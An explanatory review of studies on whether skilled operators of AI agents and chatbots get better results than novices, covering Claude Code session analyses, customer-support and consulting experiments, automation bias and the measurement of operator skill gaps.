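# Expert and novice operators of AI agents: does the gap in safety and results last?

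## What an operator of an AI agent does, and how a skill gap is measured

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal through a series of steps and chooses most of those steps itself. An agent, usually built around a large language model, reads files, runs commands, checks the results and picks its next action until it finishes or cannot proceed, whereas a chatbot stops after giving an answer. A self-driving car is also an agent in this broad sense, though its actions are steering and braking.

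An AI system still needs an operator, the person who gives it a task, supervises it and accepts or rejects its work. Operators vary enormously. A software engineer and a shop owner can use the same coding agent, and a specialist and a worried patient can describe the same symptoms to the same medical model. The operator gap is the difference in results between skilled and unskilled operators of the same system. If skilled operators get much safer results, and continue to as models improve, that is a reason to let only a specialist team (a small trained group that runs a system on behalf of everyone else) handle the riskiest uses. If the gap shrinks with each new model, that restriction adds less and less safety.

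### The operator's four jobs

An operator chooses the task, specifies it, watches the work, and accepts or rejects the result. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of how people use the AI company's coding agent Claude Code, gives the example of an accountant who has never used the programming language Python and directs the agent to write a Python script that reconciles accounts.

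Choosing the task means judging whether the work suits the agent. Reconciliation probably does, because it follows rules that the accountant can state, but deciding whether a client's revenue figures are honest may not. Specifying the task means telling the agent exactly which rules the script must enforce and what counts as done. The specification is important because a coding agent may take ten or more actions on one instruction, and it decides for itself whatever the instruction leaves open.

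How much the operator still has to watch the agent depends on the set-up. Some coding agents ask permission before each step, and many have an auto-approve setting that lets them act without asking. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, lists five roles for the user, from most to least hands-on: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. "Operator" there means only a user who does the long-term planning and calls on the agent for support, but in the wider sense all five are operators. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), an approver is involved only when the agent fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs consent. An observer can read activity logs but can step in only by using an emergency off switch. The paper lists keeping approvers from disengaging and giving meaningless approvals as an open problem.

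The operator's last job is to accept or reject the system's answer. Replacing that answer with another is called an override. Anthropic's accountant notices that the script mishandles an unusual case at month-end close. Visible checks easily miss this kind of error, called a silent defect, because the script runs and the totals look plausible. Finding it takes knowledge of accounting, but not of Python.

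### Which skill?

The phrase "skilled operator" is too loose because it can refer to domain expertise, tool experience or general technical skill. Domain expertise is knowledge of the task's subject, such as accounting rules or radiology. Tool experience is time and practice with a particular AI system, whatever the subject, and includes knowing how much to put in one instruction or which kinds of request tend to go wrong. General technical skill includes abilities such as programming. The accountant has a great deal of domain expertise and no programming skill, and might have used the agent for a year or for an afternoon.

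In ordinary data, these three kinds of expertise tend to occur together. A software engineer who works with a coding agent every day knows the codebase and the tool and can program, so it is hard to tell which of the three produced a good result. To separate them, a researcher has to compare people who differ in one and match in the others, or assign one at random, for instance by training half of a group to use the tool. Domain expertise also depends on the task, so an experienced engineer is a beginner in an unfamiliar programming language.

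The distinction between tool experience and domain expertise matters for any restriction on who may operate a system. Tool experience comes with practice, and a company could require it as it requires induction training. If the gap between operators comes mostly from tool experience, a short course might close it. Domain expertise may take ten years to acquire, so the choice of operator matters much more if that is the source of the gap.

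### Three questions about the same numbers

Research on skill and AI often conflates three questions that can have different answers. In an invented example, a novice working without AI scores 50 out of 100 on a test, and an expert scores 80. With an AI system, the novice scores 75 and the expert scores 85. The system scores 90 when it has the full case and no person steers it, a result called "AI alone".

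In this example, the novice gains more from AI than the expert does (25 points against 5), but the expert still scores 10 points higher when both use it. Neither person with AI beats the AI alone. It would be true to report that AI narrowed the gap between the two people from 30 points to 10, that expertise still helps, or that both people made the AI's results worse. The operator gap is the 10 points, because it compares people who are using the same system. Novices can gain a lot from AI whether the operator gap is large, small or zero.

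An operator can drag the result below AI alone by giving the system an incomplete account of the case, or by overriding answers that were right. The second possibility has a simple arithmetic. Suppose that an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and the operator overrides 10 of its answers. If 6 of the 10 were AI errors and the operator fixes them all, the operator has also spoiled 4 correct answers, and the total rises to 92. If only 3 were errors, the operator fixes 3 and spoils 7, and the total falls to 86. In general, if the AI is right in *A* cases and the operator makes *k* overrides, of which *e* land on errors and repair them, the total is

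*A* + *e* − (*k* − *e*) = *A* + 2*e* − *k*.

Overriding therefore improves results only when more than half of the overrides correct errors. An operator who overrode ten cases at random would, on average, correct one error and end with 82 cases right. Improving results this way also gets harder as the AI improves. If the AI is right in 98 cases, an operator who makes ten overrides and fixes the only two errors still ends with 92 cases right.

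To override the system usefully, an operator must therefore know a fact that never reached it or understand that type of case better than it does. A general suspicion that machines make mistakes is not enough. However, the calculation treats every case as equally important, which matters for safety because an operator who prevents three disasters and spoils seven trivial answers has lowered the score but may well have done the right thing.

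Experiments also support the warning from the arithmetic. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled more than 100 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024; first draft 2023) cites that result as a reason for caution, although it became one of the main sources of a more optimistic view.

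### Where "AI helps novices most" came from

The three economists studied 5,172 customer support workers at a large American business software firm. Most of them worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small business owners in the United States. An AI tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3, a model now several generations old, followed each chat and suggested replies, which the worker could send, edit or ignore. The firm introduced the tool mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Workers got access at different times, so the economists could compare each worker's change in output with that of colleagues who did not have the tool yet.

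Access to the tool raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average, and by 36% among the least skilled fifth of workers. The most skilled fifth resolved issues no faster to any significant degree, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the tool passed on the habits of the best workers, whose chats were given extra weight in its training. In their view, weak workers learned new solutions from it, but strong workers were shown methods they already used and were tempted to take the quicker option. The economists also checked whether weak workers had improved only because they were returning to their usual performance after a bad period, and found no strong evidence of this.

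These results show who gained most but are less informative about who performed best afterward, though the published figures allow a rough estimate. The least skilled fifth of workers gained about 0.5 resolved issues an hour. If that was a 36% increase, they rose from about 1.4 to about 1.9, close to the average of 1.97 for all workers before they received the tool. The group that gained most therefore very likely remained behind its more skilled colleagues.

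The study did not measure how AI performs alone, because the tool never answered a customer by itself. Workers adopted 38% of its suggestions on average. Those who followed it most closely in their first month gained close to 25% in productivity, compared with 10% for those who followed it least. This might suggest that many of the rejections were mistakes, but the workers who stood to benefit most may also have been the readiest to follow. The economists had no data on wages or hiring, and their measures of quality (whether the firm counted the issue as resolved, and whether the customer was satisfied) might miss harm that the advice caused a month later. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a later field experiment at Alibaba, also found signs that AI assistance can disrupt the workflow of top performers in customer service.

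The other influential study, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2026), covered highly educated professionals. In a 2023 experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus a short overview of how to write instructions for it. About half of the consultants worked on inventing and marketing a new product. In this group, AI users completed 12.2% more of the tasks and worked about 25% faster. Graders also rated their work higher, with average scores of 5.68 for those with GPT-4 and 5.86 for those who also had the overview, compared with 4.38 for those without AI.

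Again the weaker performers gained more. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), consultants who had scored in the lower half on an unaided baseline task improved by 31%, and those in the upper half by 11%. MIT Sloan reported that the 2023 working paper had put the gains higher, at 43% and 17%. All the consultants worked at a firm that hires around 1% of its applicants. Even those in the lower half were not novices in the way a patient is a novice at medicine, so the figures cannot show what happens when the operator has no domain expertise.

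The researchers gave the remaining consultants a case chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. The consultants had to decide which of a company's brands deserved investment, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. GPT-4 handled the figures but missed the decisive clue, which was in the interviews. Without AI, 84% of consultants reached the correct answer, compared with 71% of those given GPT-4 and 60% of those given GPT-4 and the overview. The difference between the two AI groups might be chance, as each had only about 120 people, but it doesn't support the idea that a brief lesson in using the tool protects against its errors. Graders rated the AI users' memos as more coherent than those of the unaided consultants, even though the AI users were wrong more often.

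Dell'Acqua and colleagues did not test GPT-4 working alone. GPT-4 is also far behind current models, so the 2023 frontier between tasks AI could and could not do well is out of date. Their finding that consultants could not tell from the look of a task which side it was on is less dated.

### Automation bias and the supervisor's lost practice

Most of the consultants who worked without AI solved the brand case, and because assignment was random, those who used AI were probably no less able. They had the necessary knowledge but did not apply it. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. Because of this tendency, an expert in charge may not catch the errors, since expertise helps only if the expert checks the work.

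The problem is much older than language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial plants with examples from aircraft cockpits, describes what happens when engineers automate the normal running of a process and leave a person to watch for faults. Manual skills decay without use, so an experienced operator may become an inexperienced one after years of monitoring. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Yet the operator usually has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the work demands more skill than average.

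Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happened on it. Making operators write a log does not solve this, since people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are, and they may click "approve" just as inattentively. Automatic control can also compensate for a developing fault, hiding it until it is beyond control. When engineers install a computer because it decides better and faster than a person, the person cannot check each decision in real time and can only judge more generally whether the outcome seems acceptable.

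Bainbridge also argued that the automated systems of her day relied on the skill of operators who had learned by running plants by hand, and that their successors would have no chance to acquire that skill. She suggested regular periods of hands-on control or, failing that, practice on simulators. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, where a person rarely needs to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

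Evidence from the support workers partly suggests the opposite. When the AI tool went down, workers who had used it for some months still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. The improvement appeared among those who had followed its suggestions closely, so they seem to have learned from it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that outages were rare and the estimates noisy, and speed is only one part of the job. A newcomer who picks up good habits from a tool is also in a different position from a veteran who stops practising, so loss of skill among experts needs separate evidence.

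### What a lasting gap would look like

An experiment with a single model measures the gap between skilled and unskilled operators at one moment. To learn whether the gap lasts, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with successive models, using the same tasks and the same kinds of operator. If the tasks change, a wider gap may only mean that they became harder. The gap may also appear to close because last year's novices have become experienced users, even if the change of model did not narrow it. The tasks must remain hard enough for the later models, since a test on which everyone scores near 100 cannot reveal a difference.

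Even clean data can show a skill gap shrinking or staying the same, depending on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. In the invented example, the novice with AI makes 25 errors in 100 and the expert makes 15. If a later model cuts these to 10 and 6, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 4, but the novice still makes two-thirds more errors than the expert. Someone who cares about total harm will look at the difference, while someone choosing between two operators for a dangerous job may reasonably look at the ratio.

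An experiment with translators came close to the right design. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave 300 professionals the same set of texts and randomly assigned each of them to one of 13 models of different sizes, or to no AI. Merali divided them into faster and slower groups by their speed on a baseline task done without AI. For every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, the slower group cut its time per task by 21.1% and the faster group by 4.9%. Among the models tested, the strongest of which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, better AI narrowed the difference in speed. Fast translators are not always good ones, however, and Merali did not report translation quality separately for the two groups.

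A year later, Merali's second paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), extended the method to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, and added a comparison with AI alone. The quality of the models' own work rose steadily with computing power, but the quality of the work people did with their help stayed flat from one model to the next. Merali attributes this to people stopping once the work seems good enough. The pay may have encouraged them to stop, since any grade of 2 out of 7 or higher earned the basic fee. Nearly all the participants were experienced professionals, and they used text-only chatbots rather than full agents. If the pattern holds more widely, the gap between skilled and unskilled operators could stay constant or vanish while both fall further behind the system they are supposed to supervise.

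## Who succeeds with a coding agent: 400,000 Claude Code sessions

Merali's participants used chatbots on tasks that a researcher had set. Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code instead covers everyday use of an agent, in about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the operator and the agent take about four turns each. After each instruction, Claude, the model behind the agent, takes about ten actions on average before it hands back control. In total, 56% of the sessions consisted of writing, fixing, testing or orchestrating code. In the rest, operators ran software, planned changes, explored existing systems, analysed data or wrote documents.

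In this observational study, users chose their own tasks, and Anthropic analysed the records afterward. To protect privacy, the researchers saw only aggregate figures. A model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the transcripts and sorted them into categories, so the findings about skill and success depend on how well it rated the sessions.

### How a model rated expertise and success

For each session, the model rated the operator on a five-point scale from novice to expert. Anthropic told it to consider how precisely the operator framed directions, what the operator asked Claude to verify, and whether the operator tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the operator. In Anthropic's examples, the novice's instructions are generic and imply no knowledge of the subject, while the expert's show deep knowledge of the codebase and its technical environment.

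The rating describes a person's expertise in one task, so the same person can receive different ratings on the same day. The accountant who has never used Python rates as an expert on the reconciliation script, while a senior engineer asking a first question about Rust rates as a beginner. However, the model inferred expertise from the operators' behaviour, and nobody tested what they knew.

The model first read the full transcript and judged whether the operator had succeeded, partially succeeded, failed, or had no clear goal. Anthropic excluded the sessions without a clear goal, about 7.7% of the total, from the comparisons. The model then scored the evidence of success, including three hard signals: passing tests, code the operator had committed to the project's version history, and the operator's explicit confirmation that the work was right. It separately scored signs of failure, such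 as errors, failed tests, repeated attempts and complaints. Anthropic counts a session as a verified success if the model judged it successful and found at least one hard signal of success.

This is a demanding standard. If the accountant's script works but the accountant closes the window without saying so, the session may count as a success but not as a verified one. This is partly why the verified rates are low for everyone, and they don't measure the share of sessions in which the agent did its job.

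Experts might also do better because they pick different work. To reduce this problem, Anthropic compared sessions from the same month that involved the same kind of work, on the same subject, and in the same band of estimated value. It based the value on what the job would cost on a freelance marketplace. It also compared people in software occupations separately from people in other occupations.

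### What separated novices from everyone else

The table gives the adjusted results. A session "hit trouble" if the model found verified evidence of failure along the way. A session that hit trouble counts as abandoned if the model also classified it as a failure and it produced no code.

| Outcome | Novice | More expert operators |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate to expert) |
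| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate to expert) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate to expert) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all levels above novice) |

Verified success rises by about 13 percentage points from novice to intermediate, but only by about 5 more from intermediate to expert. On the looser measure, success barely rises beyond the intermediate level. Anthropic concludes that a working grasp of the subject captures most of the benefit and that deep specialisation adds only a little. This suggests that, for employers choosing who should direct a coding agent, excluding complete beginners matters more than finding the best specialist. However, an average success rate could hide a benefit of deep expertise if specialists mostly prevent rare but serious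 errors.

The abandonment rate drops even more abruptly just above the novice level, then stays roughly the same, so even slight knowledge of the subject seems to help people keep going when a session runs into trouble. The groups are not fully comparable, because experts hit trouble less often and tend to do so on harder problems. Anthropic estimates that the most expert operators' troubled sessions were worth about twice as much as those of novices. Experts still recovered more often, although this difference should make recovery harder for them.

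Giving up is also one of the safer ways for a session to fail, because it produces no code, while deploying a faulty program may harm other people. The study measured whether operators got what they wanted but did not directly measure harm. This limitation became more important over the period, as the share of sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%.

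The agent also worked independently for longer stretches when the operator had more expertise. Each prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output in typical novice sessions, compared with about 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions. But much of this difference comes from the circumstances in which experts use the tool. When Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the work, the month, the operator's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale added 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions and 63% more output, compared with 140% and more than 400% in the raw figures.

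An expert's instruction may lead to a long chain of actions because it is clear enough for the agent to follow without asking for help, but more can also go wrong before anyone checks the work. The risk depends partly on the operator's habits of approving and interrupting the agent's actions, which the expertise rating does not measure.

### Why programmers had so small an advantage

People in software-related occupations were only slightly better than others at directing a coding agent. In sessions that produced code, they reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. The rates of at least partial success were 89% and 88%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups was within seven points of the software group on verified success, and managers did slightly better than the software group.

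Anthropic had no employment records, so the model also inferred people's occupations from clues such as file names, vocabulary and the documents they mentioned. It was able to do this in about 70% of sessions. Anthropic told it not to treat coding itself as evidence of a coding job, so a lawyer who builds a script to flag missing clauses in contracts counts as a lawyer, even though nearly all of the session is software work.

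That lawyer helps explain how the two results fit together. The lawyer knows which clauses a contract needs and can recognise a false alarm, and the agent can write the script. Across the study, operators made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. Knowledge of the problem helps with planning, which operators still mostly do, while programming skill mostly helps with execution, which the agent has largely taken over.

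People also tend to bring problems from their own field. The occupational comparison mostly compares engineers working on software with lawyers, managers and scientists working on problems of their own, and many people in each group were probably experts at what they were doing. It therefore doesn't show that a lawyer could take over an engineer's work on a payment system, or that the engineer could take over the lawyer's contracts.

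Two other factors may explain part of the result. Lawyers and managers who choose to use a coding agent are probably more comfortable with technology than most of their colleagues. Anthropic also reports the occupational figures as simple shares, without the adjustments it made when comparing levels of expertise, so people outside software may have done well partly because they attempted easier programs. Anthropic suggests that managers may lead because skill in managing people transfers to directing an agent, but notes that they may just be more likely to confirm in writing that they got what they asked for, which counts as evidence of success.

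The occupational gap stayed about the same over the seven months, while success rates rose in both groups. This doesn't settle whether the expertise gap lasts. The study's main text gives only whole-period averages for that gap, despite the word "persistent" in the title. Anthropic treats the question as open and argues that falling returns to expertise would suggest that models were starting to supply the judgement operators now bring.

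Even a clear trend would have been hard to interpret, because the work changed. Between October and April, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%. If people give better models harder tasks, the gap could stay constant even as the models get better at helping novices with any given task. The data also end in April 2026, so they don't cover models released since then.

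### How far to trust the ratings

The study's most serious weakness is that the expertise and success ratings come from the same transcript. A model that has read a successful session may rate the operator as more expert because of the outcome. An operator who asks Claude to verify its work also looks more expert, and the same request may lead Claude to run tests. Passing tests are one of the hard signals that make a success count as verified. Some of the difference between 15% and 33% could therefore reflect a habit of testing, which a novice could learn quickly, rather than deeper knowledge of the subject.

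Corrections could distort the measured link between expertise and success in either direction. If Claude has to keep correcting a confused operator, the session is likely to look both inexpert and unsuccessful, which would exaggerate the link. An operator who corrects Claude looks more expert, but Anthropic also counts pushing back on the output as a sign of trouble, which would make the link look weaker. It isn't obvious which effect is larger. A cleaner design would rate expertise from the opening instruction alone, before the outcome could influence the rating.

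Anthropic checked the model's labels against telemetry, the automatic record of events such as lines of code added or deleted. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code showed code changes. The model's ratings also correlated with the telemetry in the expected directions, and they agreed with a stronger reference model's ratings in most sessions. Anthropic considered using human ratings as a standard of comparison but thought many sessions were too long and complex for people to label reliably.

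These checks make it less likely that the ratings are noise, but they do less to address the concern that the two ratings share a source. Telemetry can confirm that someone changed code, but not that they understood the problem. The same successful ending can bias a second model that reads the same transcript. Adjusting for type of work accounts for differences between tasks but leaves the overlap between the two ratings in place.

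Some of what the June study calls domain expertise may be practice with the tool. People can learn to give precise instructions and ask for verification by using an agent, but Anthropic does not list tool experience among the study's controls. Anthropic's March 2026 Economic Index report, which covers Claude conversations more broadly, found that people who had used Claude for six months or longer succeeded more often than newer users, even after controlling for the type of task and the model, according to the trade news site PPC Land. The June study also offers little evidence of how individuals learn over time, because it includes only about 1.7 sessions per person on average.

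The listed controls for the success rates also don't include the choice of model, although Anthropic controlled for model family when it compared the amount of work per prompt. If experts tended to choose stronger models, part of their advantage would come from the model. Comparing sessions from the same month reduces this problem, but operators could still choose between models within a month.

Anthropic also could not see whether anyone used the code after a session ended, or whether it produced anything of value. A program can pass its tests and still contain a hidden defect, so verified success is weak evidence that an operator can catch such mistakes. The study excludes non-interactive use, in which an automated pipeline calls the agent or a person runs a single prompt without a conversation. Anthropic says such use is a substantial share of activity. Operators steer the agent less there,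 so the results for interactive sessions may not apply.

Anthropic conducted the study and also sells Claude Code. The finding that lawyers and managers can do almost as well as engineers is good for sales, although the poor results for novices are less so. Outsiders cannot rerun the analysis because the transcripts are private, but they could apply similar ratings to SWE-chat, a public collection of coding agent sessions that Anthropic used for many of its examples, and have human experts judge a sample. Until somebody does, the direction of the expertise effect seems more credible than its exact size.

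### When the expert at computers is the novice

A randomised experiment avoids some of these problems. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) tested whether generative AI lets people do the work of a different specialism. They asked 78 employees of IG Group, a UK financial trading company, to produce an article for the company's website. Twelve were web analysts, whose job included writing such articles. Twenty-six were marketing specialists, who understood the purpose of the articles but did not normally write them. The remaining 40 were technology specialists, such as software developers and data scientists, whose work was unrelated to marketing.

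Each participant planned the structure, keywords and main points of an article, then wrote it. The researchers randomly gave some participants access to IG's own AI tool. The tool, now old, was a writing assistant, not an agent that worked through a long task by itself. Rand (2026) reports in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* that the researchers and IG's AI team designed the experiment in 2024.

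At the planning stage, AI removed the gap between web analysts, marketers and technologists. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) reports the average grades IG executives gave their plans on a scale from 1 to 5. Without AI, the web analysts scored 3.82, the marketers 3.04 and the technologists 3.02. With AI, they scored 4.12, 4.18 and 4.05 respectively. A plan follows a template, and even a novice can probably tell whether a suggested heading makes sense.

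In writing the article, by contrast, the analysts scored 3.96 with AI and the marketers 3.92, but the technologists scored only about 3.4. Harvard Business Review reports the technologists' score as 3.38 with AI and 3.42 without it, while Rand gives 3.42 as the score with AI. Either way, they scored at least half a point below the other two groups. AI still cut the average writing time across the experiment from 87 minutes to 22.

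Interviews in *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) suggest that the technologists fell behind because they treated the article like technical documentation. They removed marketing language whose purpose they didn't recognise, cut the text below the best length for search engines and deleted the lines that invited readers to take a next step. One data scientist, unsure what the tool's output was meant to achieve, admitted, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'" The tool's output reflected more knowledge of the task than the technologists had, and many of their changes made the article worse.

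Harvard Business Review reports that many other technologists simply copied and pasted the tool's suggestions. Bojinov, one of the researchers, told the workplace publication Charter that people working in an area they don't understand "are just performing at the baseline of the model". They might catch a blatant error but generally can't improve the text. If he is right, the technologists who pasted should have scored about as well as AI alone, and those who edited badly should have scored lower. Neither Harvard Business Review nor Rand gives a grade for the tool's unedited text, so it is unclear how much the bad edits lowered scores or whether the marketers improved on the tool's text.

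The experiment nonetheless helps separate the kinds of skill that the Claude Code data mix together. Candelon and Bojinov describe the technologists as highly capable with AI tools, and they had more general technical skill than the marketers, but neither advantage made up for their lack of marketing knowledge. Software developers at IG struggled to direct a writing tool because they didn't know what a good article looked like, whereas the lawyers and accountants in the Claude Code data could direct a coding agent well because they understood the problem they wanted it to solve.

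However, the experts' average in each condition comes from fewer than a dozen people, because the researchers split the 12 web analysts between those with AI and those without. The marketers' near-identical score doesn't prove that they had become as good as the analysts. Charter also points out that the tasks were narrow and that software engineers might have done better than marketers at building a new product feature.

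The grades also followed a scoring chart from IG's head of research, and some of the technologists' mistakes were in house style. A company can write down its preferred length and rules for addressing readers, and a current model could follow them from the first draft. Candelon and Bojinov expect the limits they found to shift as AI improves, and advise companies to keep reassessing them. But a better first draft would help the technologists only if they didn't change it.

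## How long-time users supervise coding agents

IG's technologists were good with AI tools but didn't know what a marketing article needed. Tool experience could still matter when people direct an agent on work they understand. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares Claude Code users by their number of past sessions and finds that more experienced users supervise the agent differently.

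At the time, Claude Code asked permission before each action unless the operator changed the settings. Operators with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced operators also interrupted the agent more often. Operators with around ten sessions interrupted it in about 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), while more experienced operators did so in about 9%.

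Anthropic explains the combination as a change in how users supervise. Beginners check each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong or needs redirecting, perhaps with a better instinct for when to do so. Anthropic concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

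### Other reasons to interrupt more

The rise in interruptions is only limited evidence that experienced operators watch the agent more closely. An operator who approves each step can stop a bad action by refusing it, while one who uses auto-approve has to interrupt. Some of the extra interruptions probably replace refusals that a beginner would have made at the approval prompt. The interruption rate is also measured per turn, not per action. If an experienced operator's turns contain twice as many actions as a beginner's, an experienced operator who interrupts 9% of turns stops the agent slightly less often per action than a beginner who interrupts 5%.

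Operators often interrupt agents for reasons other than catching a mistake. When Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause, it found that operators were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of them. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Smaller shares came from operators who already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

Anthropic notes that experienced operators may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that new operators may approve each step only because that is the product's default. The people who stay may also differ from those who leave. The comparison covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and was published on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged almost five a day. These users may have been comfortable with auto-approve from the start.

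As models improved and Anthropic's own staff gained practice, the staff's average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, and the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These figures don't contradict the main result, which is measured per turn rather than per session, but they make it hard to treat frequent interruption as a mark of skill.

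Long turns also raise the older problem of keeping an operator's attention. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, short enough for anyone to watch. But the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January, well past Bainbridge's half-hour limit for monitoring a quiet display. Their length didn't jump when new models came out but grew steadily, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that operators' trust was growing as well as the models' ability.

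Even an attentive expert may not object when the agent makes a plausible choice. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026), a randomised trial, asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with a coding agent and recommend a policy. At each of four analytical decisions, the agent favoured one of two defensible options, selected by a coin flip that the participants did not know about. They went with the agent's choice 86% of the time, against 50% expected by chance, yet more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The participants had not missed any errors, since both options were defensible, but an operator who steps in only when something looks wrong will leave many such decisions to the agent.

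### Whether practice improves results

The March Economic Index report, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), measures the advantage of long-standing Claude users, defined as those who had signed up at least six months earlier. It covers ordinary chat use during one week in February and relies on Claude's own assessment of success.

Long-time users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users, partly because they brought different tasks. The difference was about 3 points within the same narrow type of request, such as the financial valuation of a specific company, and about 4 points once Anthropic also controlled for the model, the country and the kind of use.

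This effect is small compared with that of domain expertise. In the Claude Code sessions, operators at the intermediate level and above reached at least partial success 14 or 15 percentage points more often than novices. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined success differently and covered different products, but nothing in it suggests that a few months with the tool can replace knowledge of the subject.

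The true effect of practice could be larger or smaller than 4 points. Somebody who opened an account a year ago and rarely used it counts as long-standing, which would dilute the effect. But people who got poor results have had time to leave, and early adopters may have been more technical to begin with, which would inflate it. Anthropic acknowledges both problems. Controlling for the task doesn't remove them, because two people can bring the same request and differ in ability. Following the same people from their first week would give more convincing evidence.

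Operators who had used Claude for longer were more likely to work through a problem with it over several exchanges, and less likely to hand over the whole job in one instruction. Anthropic had earlier suspected the opposite. In the Claude Code data, experienced operators gave the agent more freedom. These findings can both be true, because an operator can let an agent take fifty steps unsupervised and then challenge the result at length.

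### More failures, but more visible ones

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, studied how this kind of back-and-forth relates to failure in about 27,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of transcripts that people shared in return for free access to ChatGPT. The conversations date from May 2023 to July 2025 and involve models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1-mini, all far behind current ones. Potts and Sudhof based their main results on the 20,969 conversations left after they removed two large clusters of unusual use, such as thousands of copies of one viral prompt.

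For each conversation, a model rated the operator's fluency (skill in working with AI) on a four-level scale. Highly fluent operators typically refined a request over several turns, while passively accepting answers was the strongest sign of low fluency. Other models then searched for signs of failure. A failure was visible if the operator openly signaled it, for instance by correcting the AI, and invisible if the conversation seemed to end normally but missed its goal.

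Of the most fluent operators' conversations, 64% contained some sign of failure, compared with 24% for the least fluent. Potts and Sudhof call this a paradox, and resolve it by pointing out that most of the fluent operators' failures were visible. Multiplying out their percentages gives the share of all conversations in each category:

| Share of all conversations | Most fluent | Least fluent |
|---|---|---|
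| Visible failure only | 38% | 3% |
| Both visible and invisible failure | 12% | under 1% |
| Invisible failure only | 14% | 21% |
| Any sign of failure | 64% | 24% |

Whether fluent operators had fewer hidden failures depends on whether the mixed cases are counted. The most fluent group's rate of hidden failure was 14% against 21% when those cases are excluded, but 26% against 21% when they are included. Fluent operators also attempted much harder tasks, with an average complexity of 3.1 on a five-point scale compared with 1.5, so a similar rate of hidden failure would still reflect well on them.

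After Potts and Sudhof adjusted for complexity, subject and conversation length, each step up the fluency scale was associated with about 12% higher odds of success and twice the odds that a failure was visible. The adjustment for length may overstate fluent operators' success, because people who keep trying to fix a failure make the conversation longer. The definition of success works against these operators, because any sign of failure in a conversation rules out success. An operator who spots an error and gets it fully corrected can still count as having failed.

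As with Anthropic's expertise ratings, both measures come from the same transcript, so pushing back raises a user's fluency rating and also makes the failure visible. A model's ratings also can't capture what a user noticed but didn't mention. Someone who recognises a useless answer and closes the window leaves much the same transcript as someone who believes it.

WildChat's contributors were anonymous, and Potts and Sudhof rated fluency by how people behaved in one conversation, not by how long they had used the tool. They also did not measure domain expertise, and a newcomer who knows the subject well might push back at the right moments and be rated fluent. The study supports the value of active checking, but it can't show where the habit comes from.

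### Corrections that make the work worse

Pushing back on an agent improves the work only if the corrections are good. The accounting firm KPMG and the University of Texas at Austin's McCombs School of Business tested this in a field study published in July 2026. According to KPMG's *AI is redefining career success. Empower your talent to thrive*, the researchers gave 523 junior US staff who had been at the firm for less than 18 months realistic tasks, such as analysing a business's finances and recommending what it should do. Each person worked with an AI agent, and the agent also did every task alone for comparison.

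*Shaping Early-Career Success in the Age of AI*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports that 50.1% of staff working with an AI agent got better results than the agent did alone, 25.8% got comparable results, and 24.1% got worse results.

The staff who did worse than the AI had scored as well on critical thinking, domain knowledge and AI literacy as those who beat it. They questioned the agent's work, but often over irrelevant points, or they steered it in the wrong direction. Those who matched the AI had the lowest scores and accepted its output with little scrutiny, which was enough to put them ahead of better-qualified colleagues. Those who beat the AI structured the task for the agent, defined how to evaluate the work, and refined it over several rounds. According to HR Dive, the researchers concluded that the main difference "was how they worked with AI, not what they knew."

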